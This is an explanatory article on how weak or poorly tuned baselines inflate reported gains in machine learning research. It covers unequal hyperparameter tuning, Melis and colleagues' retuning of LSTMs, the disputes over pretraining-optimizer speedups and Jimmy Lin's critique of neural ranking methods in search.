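# The weak baselines problem: inflated gains in machine learning research

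## What is a weak baseline, and how does it inflate a reported gain?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Many papers in the field propose a new method. Researchers usually test it against an existing method, called the baseline, and report that the new one scores higher. The difference between the two scores is the reported gain.

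A reported gain depends as much on the baseline's score as on the new method's, though readers tend to look at the new method's. A baseline is weak if it scores lower than it would with proper tuning or a proper implementation, or if the authors chose it when a stronger one was available. In either case, the reported gain is larger even though the new method is no better.

The comparison normally takes place on a benchmark, a fixed task and dataset on which anyone can score a method. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the procedure as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting people do what they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. For example, a program that classifies photographs learns from the labelled training photographs, and its score is the share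 of test photographs it labels correctly. The test photographs have to be new to the program. When Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained image classifiers on the test data as a check in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, every classifier scored 100%.

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training because the model does not learn them from the data. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2026) lists examples including the number of layers in a neural network, the number of neurons per layer and the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model. A modern model can have dozens of hyperparameters. Researchers mostly find good values by trial, training the model with one combination, checking its score and then trying another. This process is called tuning, and the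 tuning budget is the number of combinations they try or the computer time they use. They compare combinations on a further held-back portion of the data, the validation set, and keep the one that scores best. They should use the test set only at the end, for the final score.

The choice of settings can decide which method looks better. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that learn to control robots or play video games from recorded behaviour. On 49 datasets, it compared versions tuned for the study with versions that used the settings recommended by each algorithm's creators, or the closest available. The tuned versions scored far higher, and tuning also changed the ranking. An algorithm called IQL scored below one called BCQ with the recommended settings but above it after tuning.

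### Unequal tuning

The most obvious weak baseline is an untuned one, where researchers spend weeks tuning their own method but run the old one only once, with its software's default settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a comparison biased. It recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and reporting the tuning budget. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) gives much the same advice.

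A researcher can weaken a baseline unintentionally. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes how a researcher might pick a schedule for changing the learning rate during training because it suits the new technique, without knowing whether it suits the baseline. Even if the researcher then tunes both methods diligently, the schedule may still put the baseline at a disadvantage.

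Suppose that two methods are equally good. For either method, the scores of randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, and each setting always gets the same score on both validation and test data. The authors try 50 independently chosen settings for the new method and keep the best, but try only one for the old method. The old method's expected score is 70. The expected maximum of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.25, so the new method's expected score is about 70 + 2 × 2.25 = 74.5. On average, the authors would report a gain of about 4.5 points even though the new method is no better.

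It will also do so reliably. The 51 settings all have the same chance of being the best, and 50 of them belong to the new method, which therefore wins with a probability of 50/51, or 98%. Here is what happens as the old method gets more settings:

| Settings tried for the old method | Expected best score of the old method | Expected gap | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 4.5 | 98% |
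| 5 | 72.3 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 20 | 73.7 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 50 | 74.5 | 0 | 50% |

Trying five settings for the baseline removes half of the false gain, because the first few tuning attempts improve the score most. These numbers are only an illustration, since real scores do not follow a neat bell curve and some methods respond to tuning more than others.

Uneven tuning is a different problem from picking a lucky run, though the two are easy to confuse. Training usually involves chance, such as in the random numbers a network starts from, so repeated runs of one method at one setting give somewhat different scores. This variation is called evaluation noise. If researchers run a single setting 50 times, the scores vary by 2 points through chance alone, and they report the best run, they again report about 74.5. But anyone who reruns the method should expect 70, and the advantage disappears. In the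 tuning example, a rerun gives 74.5 again, because the new method really does reach that score at its best setting. The mistake there is to conclude that the new method is better, since the old one would have reached the same score with the same amount of tuning.

The usual statistical precautions therefore do not help much. Repeated runs and error bars can expose a lucky run, but they do not correct for an untuned baseline. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) argue in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that statistical significance measures the variance within one setup and does not measure whether the setup was any good.

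Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much two errors had inflated their own results. They had written a small tool that selects and tunes models automatically, and they compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets. Each tool had a nominal 60 seconds per dataset, and theirs won on 57.1% of them. They then found that their tool had been choosing models by their scores on the test data. It also checked the time limit only between models, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. When they corrected both errors and reran the comparison on some of the datasets, the tool's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer differed significantly from either rival. Choosing models by test scores accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and unequal computing time accounted for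 most of the rest.

Choosing settings on the test set may be the less serious problem when everyone does it. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared this practice with choosing settings on the validation set. Using the test set raised scores by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a task of recognising paraphrases. The ranking of the models hardly changed when all of them were tuned the same way, though a method does gain an advantage if it is the only one tuned on the test set. The study tried only 30 random settings per search, and a more effective search could inflate test scores further.

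### Other ways to end up with a weak baseline

A baseline can be well tuned and still run badly because of how someone implemented or configured it. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an example in a benchmark in which language models write fast programs for graphics chips. Each program is scored by its speed relative to PyTorch, the standard software library for such work. The original benchmark timed PyTorch without a faster arithmetic mode that recent Nvidia chips support and that a user can switch on with one line of code. On problems that chain several operations together, programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were on average 1.67 times as fast as PyTorch in its slow mode, but the same programs were only 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch in its fast mode.

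A weak baseline is harder to spot when its score is copied from an earlier paper. Copying saves work and looks fair, because researchers who didn't run the baseline had no chance to sabotage it, but any mistake in the original run carries over. Rendle and colleagues found this problem on MovieLens 10M, a dataset of film ratings on which researchers had reported five years of steady progress. Methods are compared by their error in predicting ratings, so lower is better. For an established method called Bayesian matrix factorization, the papers gave an error of 0.8197, among the worst in the comparison. Rendle and colleagues set the method up carefully and got 0.7633, while the best reported result for a new method was 0.7634. Adding refinements that were about a decade old reduced the error to 0.7485, a further improvement nearly as large as that of several years of published progress. They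 acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with better tuning, but that too would show how little the published ranking had established. Omi and colleagues note that scores are sometimes also copied between papers that use different versions of a test environment, so the numbers may not even refer to the same task.

A comparison can also leave out a strong competitor altogether. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals, each of which had proposed a deep-learning method (one that uses a neural network with many layers). They had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a competing program for each task, with a 30-minute limit and no specialised chips. In 12 of the 36 cases the typical result matched or beat the published method, so a third of the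 studies had evidently missed a competitor that needed little time or computing power. The programs were not always simple, since the model was free to train neural networks and often did. For most tasks it could also see the published score it had to reach, but the programs still had to predict answers that were hidden from it.

Omissions of this kind can shape a whole line of work. SMOTE, a technique from 2002, helps a program learn a rare category by generating artificial examples of it, and researchers have been publishing improved versions ever since. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in their own papers. Neither those papers nor the independent studies in the review showed that the variants beat two simpler remedies, which are giving the rare category more weight in training and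 adjusting the score at which the program reports it. In research on feature selection, which means choosing a model's input variables, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that new methods tend to win more often in papers with fewer datasets and fewer competitors. It also concedes that the practice is hard to call unethical because authors always have some rationale for leaving a competitor out. Papers written by AI systems have the same weakness. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes one on data cleaning that closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor compared against it.

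Finally, the baseline may be a naive starting point that nobody would use in practice. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) had language models repeatedly revise programs for graphics chips to make them faster. The best program for one common operation ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the fair baseline, the version from which the search had started. The fair baseline was therefore about five times as fast as the draft, so most of the 10.6-fold speedup came from the choice of comparison. Chen reports 2.03 as the result and labels the larger number an artifact. These timings come from a single machine, and the best version, once ported to an Apple computer, ran slower than the baseline there.

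### The complaint by Lipton and Steinhardt

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four habits that they believed were spreading in the field: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify the sources of empirical gains, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and misusing language. They wrote the essay for a workshop debate and argued from examples, some from their own papers, but did not count how common each habit was.

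Of the failings that "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" lists, the failure to identify sources of gains is the one that concerns baselines. Its example is "emphasizing unnecessary modifications to neural architectures when gains actually stem from hyper-parameter tuning". In such a case, a paper credits a new architecture, meaning the way a network's parts connect, with an improvement that came from better settings. The main evidence is the work of Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who had traced a series of published improvements in language modelling to tuning. The paper also mentions similar trouble in reinforcement learning and in networks that generate images.

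Lipton and Steinhardt also describe papers that introduce several changes at once without an ablation study, an experiment that removes the parts of a method one at a time to see which produce the gain. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain. Readers then believe that they need every part, and the authors get credit for several ideas when they have done too few experiments. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. They note that it can require too much computation, and point to robustness checks and the study of individual errors as alternatives.

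An ablation study is also a limited check on the baseline because it examines the new method. A paper can include a careful ablation and still take its baseline score from a single run at default settings. The ablation produces a properly tuned version of the old method only if the authors remove every addition and tune what remains.

Lipton and Steinhardt use the phrase "weak baselines" later, in a passage on history, where they cite Armstrong and colleagues' 2009 criticism of search engine research for repeatedly comparing against the same weak baselines. The two complaints overlap but differ. Authors who tune only their own method and credit the gain to its design have both used a weak baseline and misidentified the source of the gain. The baseline is also weak if they leave out a strong competitor, even when they explain their own method perfectly.

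Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes, though they say they are speculating. Reviewers prize technical novelty, and properly tuning an old method does not seem novel. Rapid progress has made people complacent, so they excuse weak arguments when the results are strong. The field has grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and new reviewers may be more inclined to demand a new architecture. Press coverage and investors' money add to these pressures. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) made a related complaint in *Winner's Curse?*, that research culture rewards beating the previous best score more than empirical rigour.

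They advise authors to ask what worked and why, not just how well, and to make error analysis, ablation studies and robustness checks routine. Reviewers should ask themselves whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results ought to fare better than one that bundles three ideas for the same improvement, even though the bundle currently looks like more work.

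Some readers of early drafts of the essay objected that the field might progress faster with a quick, untidy literature than with a careful one. They compared it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, which takes quick, noisy steps and tends to reach a good solution sooner than a method that computes each step exactly. The essay's example is the 2012 paper on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, whose success did much to start the boom in deep learning. The paper combined several techniques without ablation studies, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the result was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worthwhile.

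Lipton and Steinhardt accept this as a valid consideration, but reply that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies, and that the field's loose habits are in good part a result of that success rather than its cause. They add that in many cases the standards they propose would take a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that an author who cannot share a good idea without breaking them should break them. The ImageNet example also supports their opponents less than it seems to, because it concerns an exceptionally large result. In the invented example above, unequal tuning alone produced a gain of 4.5 points. For a paper that reports a gain of that size, a few days of tuning the baseline could determine whether there is anything to publish.

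## What remains of a gain when both methods are tuned equally?

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) re-tested an old baseline with far more computing power than most authors could devote to one. The study, which Lipton and Steinhardt relied on, compared three designs for a language model, a program that predicts the next word or character of a text.

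All three designs are recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward from each word to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) dates from 1997 and was the usual baseline. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) appeared in 2016 and puts that information through several processing steps per word. The third design, NAS (neural architecture search), is named after the automated search through thousands of candidates that produced it. In the published results, the RHN and NAS both performed much better than the LSTM.

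Researchers compare such models by perplexity. If a model gives the N words of a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, the same as if it guessed among 60 equally likely words.

### Three recurrent networks under one tuner

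Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and used the same automatic tuner, Google Vizier, for each. Vizier fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries the settings with the largest expected improvement. The researchers used it to set the learning rate, the split of parameters between the word table and the rest of the network, and several settings that keep a network from memorising its training text.

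The table shows test scores, and lower is better on all three datasets. The retuned networks had 24 million parameters on the first two datasets and 46 million on the third, where the score is in bits per character.

| Network | Published, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Wikitext-2 | Retuned, Enwik8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28M parameters) | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25M), 62.4 (54M) | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |
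| RHN | 65.4 (24M) | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |

On Penn Treebank, a small, widely used collection of English text, the LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points, compared with 4.3 for NAS at a similar size and 3.2 for the RHN. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, better than the published NAS network with 54 million. The improvement does not depend on one laboratory's tuner, since Melis and colleagues cite parallel work by Merity and colleagues, who got an LSTM with 24 million parameters down to 57.3.

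Wikitext-2 is about twice as large as Penn Treebank, and earlier researchers had usually run it with settings tuned for the smaller dataset. A one-layer LSTM did worse with those settings, scoring 76.3 compared with 65.9 when tuned on Wikitext-2. NAS fell further behind here, perhaps because the automated search had fitted the design to Penn Treebank, though Melis and colleagues say they would need results from deeper NAS networks to tell.

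On Enwik8, a collection of 100 million characters, the LSTM and the RHN tied and NAS was slightly behind. None matched the best published RHN result of 1.27. Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as many as the RHN's creators, so all three networks, though treated equally, were probably undertrained.

### How firm is the new ranking?

Melis and colleagues retrained the best networks with different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. The scores varied by the equivalent of about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. Repeating a run from the same starting point produced almost as much variation, because the hardware adds numbers in a slightly different order each time and so rounds them differently. The best validation scores from tuning were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so luck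 had improved them only a little.

The finite size of the test text adds further uncertainty. The usual resampling methods assume independent examples, but the words in a continuous text are not independent, so Melis and colleagues looked at how stable the gap between validation and test scores was. They estimated that this source contributes 0.12 to 0.3 points of uncertainty. Considering all sources of uncertainty, they treat a difference of 1.0 as robust. The LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the RHN is well above that threshold, and its lead of 1.4 over NAS is slightly above it.

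That threshold accounts for chance but not for the choice of LSTM. In an ordinary LSTM, one gate controls how much memory to keep and another controls how much new information to admit. Melis and colleagues capped the second gate so that the two never add up to more than one. Without the cap, their four-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 61.3, behind NAS and only 0.9 ahead of the RHN. That is 3.0 points worse than with the cap, a difference three times their own threshold, although they describe LSTMs as insensitive to this change. At 10 million parameters, the ordinary version did slightly better than the capped one, and both beat the rivals comfortably. A different method of regularisation also improved the RHN, from 62.2 to 61.0.

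First place therefore depends on design details that the tuner did not search. A more modest conclusion, which Melis and colleagues also draw, still holds: the three designs are closely matched, and the large published gaps came from how people had trained them. They concede that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the RHN had less left to gain because its creators had already tuned it during development.

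The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for the four-layer LSTM alone. Melis and colleagues estimated how many trials a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per setting, would have needed to come within 3.0 points of the same result. They gave the number as 6⁵, or nearly 8,000, but five values for each of six settings make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An error of 3.0 points is more than twice the LSTM's lead over NAS, so two careful teams using ordinary grids could easily have reported opposite rankings.

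Even after 1,500 tuning trials, the baseline could still be improved. *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019), by the same lead author, used the same kind of tuner with an improved training procedure, and its plain LSTM with 24 million parameters reached 54.6. The paper's new design, which lets the input and the network's previous output adjust each other before each step, reached 51.0, a gain of 3.6 points over a strong baseline. Against the 2017 score of 58.3, the gain would have been 7.3 points, about twice as large.

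The 2019 results also show that a ranking on one small dataset may not hold on others. Transformer-XL, which uses the transformer architecture of today's language models, scored 54.5 on Penn Treebank, level with the tuned LSTM. On Enwik8 it did better than an LSTM of similar size, scoring 1.06 bits per character against 1.195. Melis and colleagues copied the Transformer-XL scores from other researchers, so the two models were not tuned equally.

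### Optimizers that were supposed to be twice as fast

An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW has long been the standard one for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Many papers have claimed that their replacements for it are 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) compared AdamW with ten of these replacements.

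Wen and colleagues first examined the AdamW baseline, for which several of the papers had copied the settings used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They changed only the learning rate and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the rival optimizers.

Giving every optimizer the same settings does not solve the problem, because their best settings differ. Lion, a rival to AdamW, works best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. The creators of Sophia, another rival, tuned AdamW's learning rate in their own software, which did not fully shuffle the training text. This made the best rate much lower. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

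They tuned all the optimizers in three phases:

1. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. (The loss is the average of −ln p, so perplexity is its exponential.) They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training text.
2. They picked out the settings whose best values changed with scale and retuned only those on six larger combinations. AdamW had four such settings and Muon, one of the rivals, had one.
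3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where a full search would have cost too much.

To measure a speedup, Wen and colleagues estimated how much text AdamW would need to reach the rival's final loss and divided it by the amount the rival had used. No rival's speedup exceeded 1.4. The strongest rivals were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which treat each table of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW scales each parameter separately. SOAP's creators had tuned their baseline independently, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

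At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank to about 1.1-fold. On ten tests of language and reasoning, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% and the one trained with AdamW 67.15%, so Muon's lower loss did not lead to a higher average score. The speedup is also measured in training text rather than time. Wen and colleagues note that good software can keep Muon's extra computation per step below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel a 1.1-fold speedup.

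A small gain in loss did remain, then, after a serious attempt at equal tuning. Its size depends on what one accepts as equal.

### Disagreement over fair tuning

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at about the same time. They trained 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 hours of GPU (graphics chip) time. On their largest standard model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS, but they did not test AdEMAMix.

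Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The other team did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give a noisier signal, and AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise. Hardware probably determined the choice of batch size, since a large cluster of chips needs large batches to keep all its chips in use.

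That cannot be the whole explanation, because Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens for the 720-million-parameter model. For that model, Wen and colleagues point to learning rates. In their own searches, values of 0.004 to 0.008 had worked best, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models. This explanation comes from only one of the two teams and is based on what it calls an initial investigation.

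The two teams also disagree about whose baseline was sound. Wen and colleagues single out the SOAP paper for its independent tuning. Semenov and colleagues recreated conditions close to that paper's and concluded that common default settings had held AdamW back, and that with better settings AdamW beat SOAP at that scale.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models by rules specific to each optimizer. Muon, SOAP and the related method Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled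 Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW on the largest model.

Such large swings are possible because loss falls very slowly with computation. Suppose that the loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation. Then for small changes

dC/C = −(1/α) × dL/L.

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computation, so a slightly wrong learning rate can create or hide the entire advantage.

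Qiu and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. They doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on larger models and found no improvement. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, they would have underestimated its speedup. But the studies differ in batch size and training text, so the check does not settle the matter.

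To counter the shrinking advantage, some of the same researchers introduced Hyperball in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Hyperball keeps the overall size of each table of parameters, and of each update to it, constant. With Hyperball, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%.

A month later, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, traced much of the effect to the learning rate. They recorded how far each Hyperball step turned the parameters, then adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step to turn them equally far. Ordinary Muon then largely reproduced Hyperball's progress, and the reverse experiment worked too. As with the LSTM, a gain that appeared to come from a design seems to have come from a setting. But they could match the schedule only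 because they had run Hyperball first. A method that finds a good schedule by itself is useful, especially if it also needs less retuning. In the Hyperball paper, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about 1.4 across model sizes, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary optimizers.

### Letting rivals tune the baseline

One way to avoid the dispute is to leave the tuning to competitors. Keller Jordan, who led the development of Muon, runs a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, requires contestants to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, as fast as they can. They may not change the stream of training text, and they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, at a significance level of 0.01. They may change almost everything else, and each record becomes the baseline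 for the next.

The early records show how the choice of baseline changes a claimed gain. The contest started in May 2024 from a run of 45 minutes. In June, Jordan cut the time to 31.4 minutes with a tuned learning rate and a newer way of encoding word positions. In October, Muon reduced it to 24.9 minutes. That was 1.26 times as fast as the record it replaced, but a paper that compared Muon with the original run could have reported a speedup of 1.8 times.

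A later version of the contest fixes the model and the data and counts training steps, which isolates the effect of the optimizer. The Hyperball paper lists 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,325 for both a tuned Muon and Muon with Hyperball, though the Hyperball run ended with a very slightly lower loss. The speedup that Hyperball gave Muon in the paper's own experiments almost disappeared when the comparison was with a Muon that contestants had tuned. However, these runs are short, and the paper reports that Hyperball's advantage grows with longer training.

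Much of the work in such a contest is tuning, and AI agents can now do it. The company Prime Intellect released the logs of about 10,000 speedrun experiments run by autonomous agents. The agents were very good at searching for settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to build on.

Contestants have less reason to work on a method that is already losing, so the contest may overstate Muon's lead over AdamW, though it measures refinements of Muon well. The AdamW figure of 5,625 steps comes from a single run, and AdamW with Hyperball needed only 4,875. Semenov and colleagues add that the methods that win short runs may not be best over the much longer training of real models. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, but reports that an early version of the recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the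 original GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, against $576 for an earlier replication.

A blog post on Muon by varunneal quotes Jordan on papers about new optimizers: "I only trust speedruns." The post also notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, two large Chinese language models, trained them with Muon. This shows that Muon works on models far larger than those used in speedruns, but it doesn't show how much longer training would have taken with a well-tuned AdamW.

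## Was Jimmy Lin right about the "neural hype" in search?

Search engine research had a problem with weak baselines well before it adopted neural networks. In 2018 Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argued that the problem had persisted, and that the much-praised neural methods for ranking documents might be no better than old ones. He published a retraction a year later, by which time his own group had tested both claims.

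### How researchers score a search engine

A document-ranking program takes a query and orders a collection of documents so that the relevant ones come first. Researchers compare programs on a test collection, which contains documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Many of these collections come from TREC, a series of evaluations in which teams submit rankings for the same queries. Lin used Robust04, a test collection from the 2004 round with 250 queries over news articles.

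The usual score is average precision (AP). If a query has R relevant documents, and the program puts the first of them at rank r₁, the second at r₂ and so on, then

AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + R/r_R) / R.

A relevant document that the program fails to return adds zero. If a query has three relevant documents, and the program returns one at rank 1 and another at rank 4 but misses the third, its AP is (1 + 2/4 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Papers report the mean AP over all queries.

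The standard old method is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a document by adding up, over the words it shares with the query,

idf × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × l/L)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, l is the document's length, L is the average document length, and idf is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The hyperparameter k₁ controls how soon further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much a document's length lowers its score.

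BM25 only matches exact words, so a search for "cars" misses an article that always writes "automobiles". Query expansion partly fixes this. One version, RM3, runs the search once, treats the top few documents as relevant, adds their characteristic words to the query and searches again. It has three more hyperparameters: how many documents to use, how many words to take from them, and how much weight to give the original query.

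### A decade of gains that did not add up

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the results that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC collections since 1998. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the scores did not rise over the decade. The team's short companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), covered 108 publications. It reported that on one collection Terrier, a free search program, beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

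Both findings can be true if each paper adds a new technique to a baseline that lacks the earlier ones. The authors report a real gain from their technique, but the next paper starts again from the same low baseline.

However, the study overstated the stagnation. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) noticed that the study's graphs mixed results for short queries with results for longer versions of the same queries, and that the best TREC scores usually came from the longer ones. When they compared only short-query results, published results had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection they re-examined, and on some collections most of them had. They still agreed that weak baselines were common.

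### Two papers and a tuned baseline

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) applied Sculley and colleagues' complaint about a research culture of "wins" to neural ranking. He chose two papers from leading venues in the previous two months and left them unnamed to avoid singling anyone out. He then tuned BM25 and RM3 on Robust04 with Anserini, his group's open-source search toolkit. His grid for RM3 alone had 27,500 combinations of settings. He chose settings on one part of the queries and scored them on the rest, using the same splits as each paper.

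| | Paper's baseline | Paper's best neural model | Lin's tuned BM25+RM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.2865 | 0.2971 | 0.2973 |
| Paper 2 | 0.238 | 0.272 | 0.2991 |

Paper 1's gain of about 0.011 vanished. The paper had carefully tuned its simplest baseline, doing as well as Lin could. But it built RM3 on a different keyword method, query likelihood, while Lin built it on BM25. He did not also run RM3 on query likelihood, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the difference came from that choice and how much from tuning. He also could not test for significance without the paper's original rankings. On a second measure, the share of relevant documents among the top 20, the neural model stayed slightly ahead.

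Paper 2 is the clearer case. Tuning BM25 without RM3 raised the baseline from 0.238 to 0.2528, which removed over two-fifths of the reported gain. With RM3 added, BM25 scored higher than every neural model in the paper. The authors had called their baselines "very strong". In their defence, Lin notes that their main experiments used another collection, and that they did improve on the earlier neural models, as they had set out to do.

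Two papers cannot show how common the problem is, and Lin said he was claiming only that such papers exist. He believed the problem was prevalent, but offered that as his opinion.

### Why careful authors publish less

Part of the difference between baselines comes from software. Programs described as implementing BM25 differ in how they split text into words, trim endings and handle rare cases, and papers seldom record these choices. Lin thought the effort researchers put into tuning baselines mattered more. Tuning a baseline only shrinks the gain they can report, so they tend to stop early. He called this confirmation bias and said he was not accusing anyone of misconduct.

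He also described an incentive that would remain even if everyone were aware of the bias. Leading conferences rarely accept a paper whose method doesn't beat its baselines. A group that tunes its baselines properly finds that some of its ideas no longer beat them, so it publishes less for the same work than rivals who tune less. Lin called this a collective action problem, because the field would be better off if everyone tuned properly, but any group that starts alone is at a disadvantage.

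He had no data on how authors behave, but the history is consistent with his account. In 2009 Armstrong and colleagues launched a website where researchers could upload results and compare them with all earlier ones. They warned that few new methods could compete with established systems, so authors who used the site would risk rejection. Lin reports that the site never caught on, although other papers had cited the Armstrong study more than 130 times.

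He therefore proposed that researchers build on Lucene, the widely used open-source search software underneath Anserini, so that they could get a good baseline with little effort. He also wanted the community to run a leaderboard that executes submitted code on hidden queries. Because neither step would change the incentive, he argued that conference chairs should forbid weak baselines, as they already forbid plagiarism. Under one rule he proposed, plain keyword methods such as BM25 would not count as competitive baselines. That rule would have disqualified Paper 2's baseline but not Paper 1's, which already included query expansion.

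### Objections

The main objection to Lin's test was that it gave neural networks too little data. Search companies record what millions of people type and click, and a network trained on those records might do far better than one trained on a few hundred judged queries. Lin conceded this, but replied that outsiders cannot check results that depend on private records. He added that neural networks had improved many other language tasks without such records, so if the networks really captured meaning, they should not need clicks to improve search.

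Lin agreed that a new approach deserves time to develop before it has to beat existing methods, provided that the papers claimed insight and not better scores. He also defended using a single collection, Robust04, because it was among the most widely used and had unusually thorough relevance judgments. He doubted that other collections would change the conclusion, but agreed that someone should try them.

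A more technical objection led to an experiment. With most neural ranking models, a method such as BM25 first picks out perhaps a thousand candidate documents, and the network then reorders them. A network that improves on a poor first ranking might therefore improve on a good one too, in which case the weak baseline would have done little harm.

### Are the gains additive?

A gain is additive if it remains when researchers add the same technique to a strong baseline. It may disappear if the technique and the baseline use the same information. For instance, RM3 already finds articles that use words related to the query, so a network that has learned to recognise related words may add little to it.

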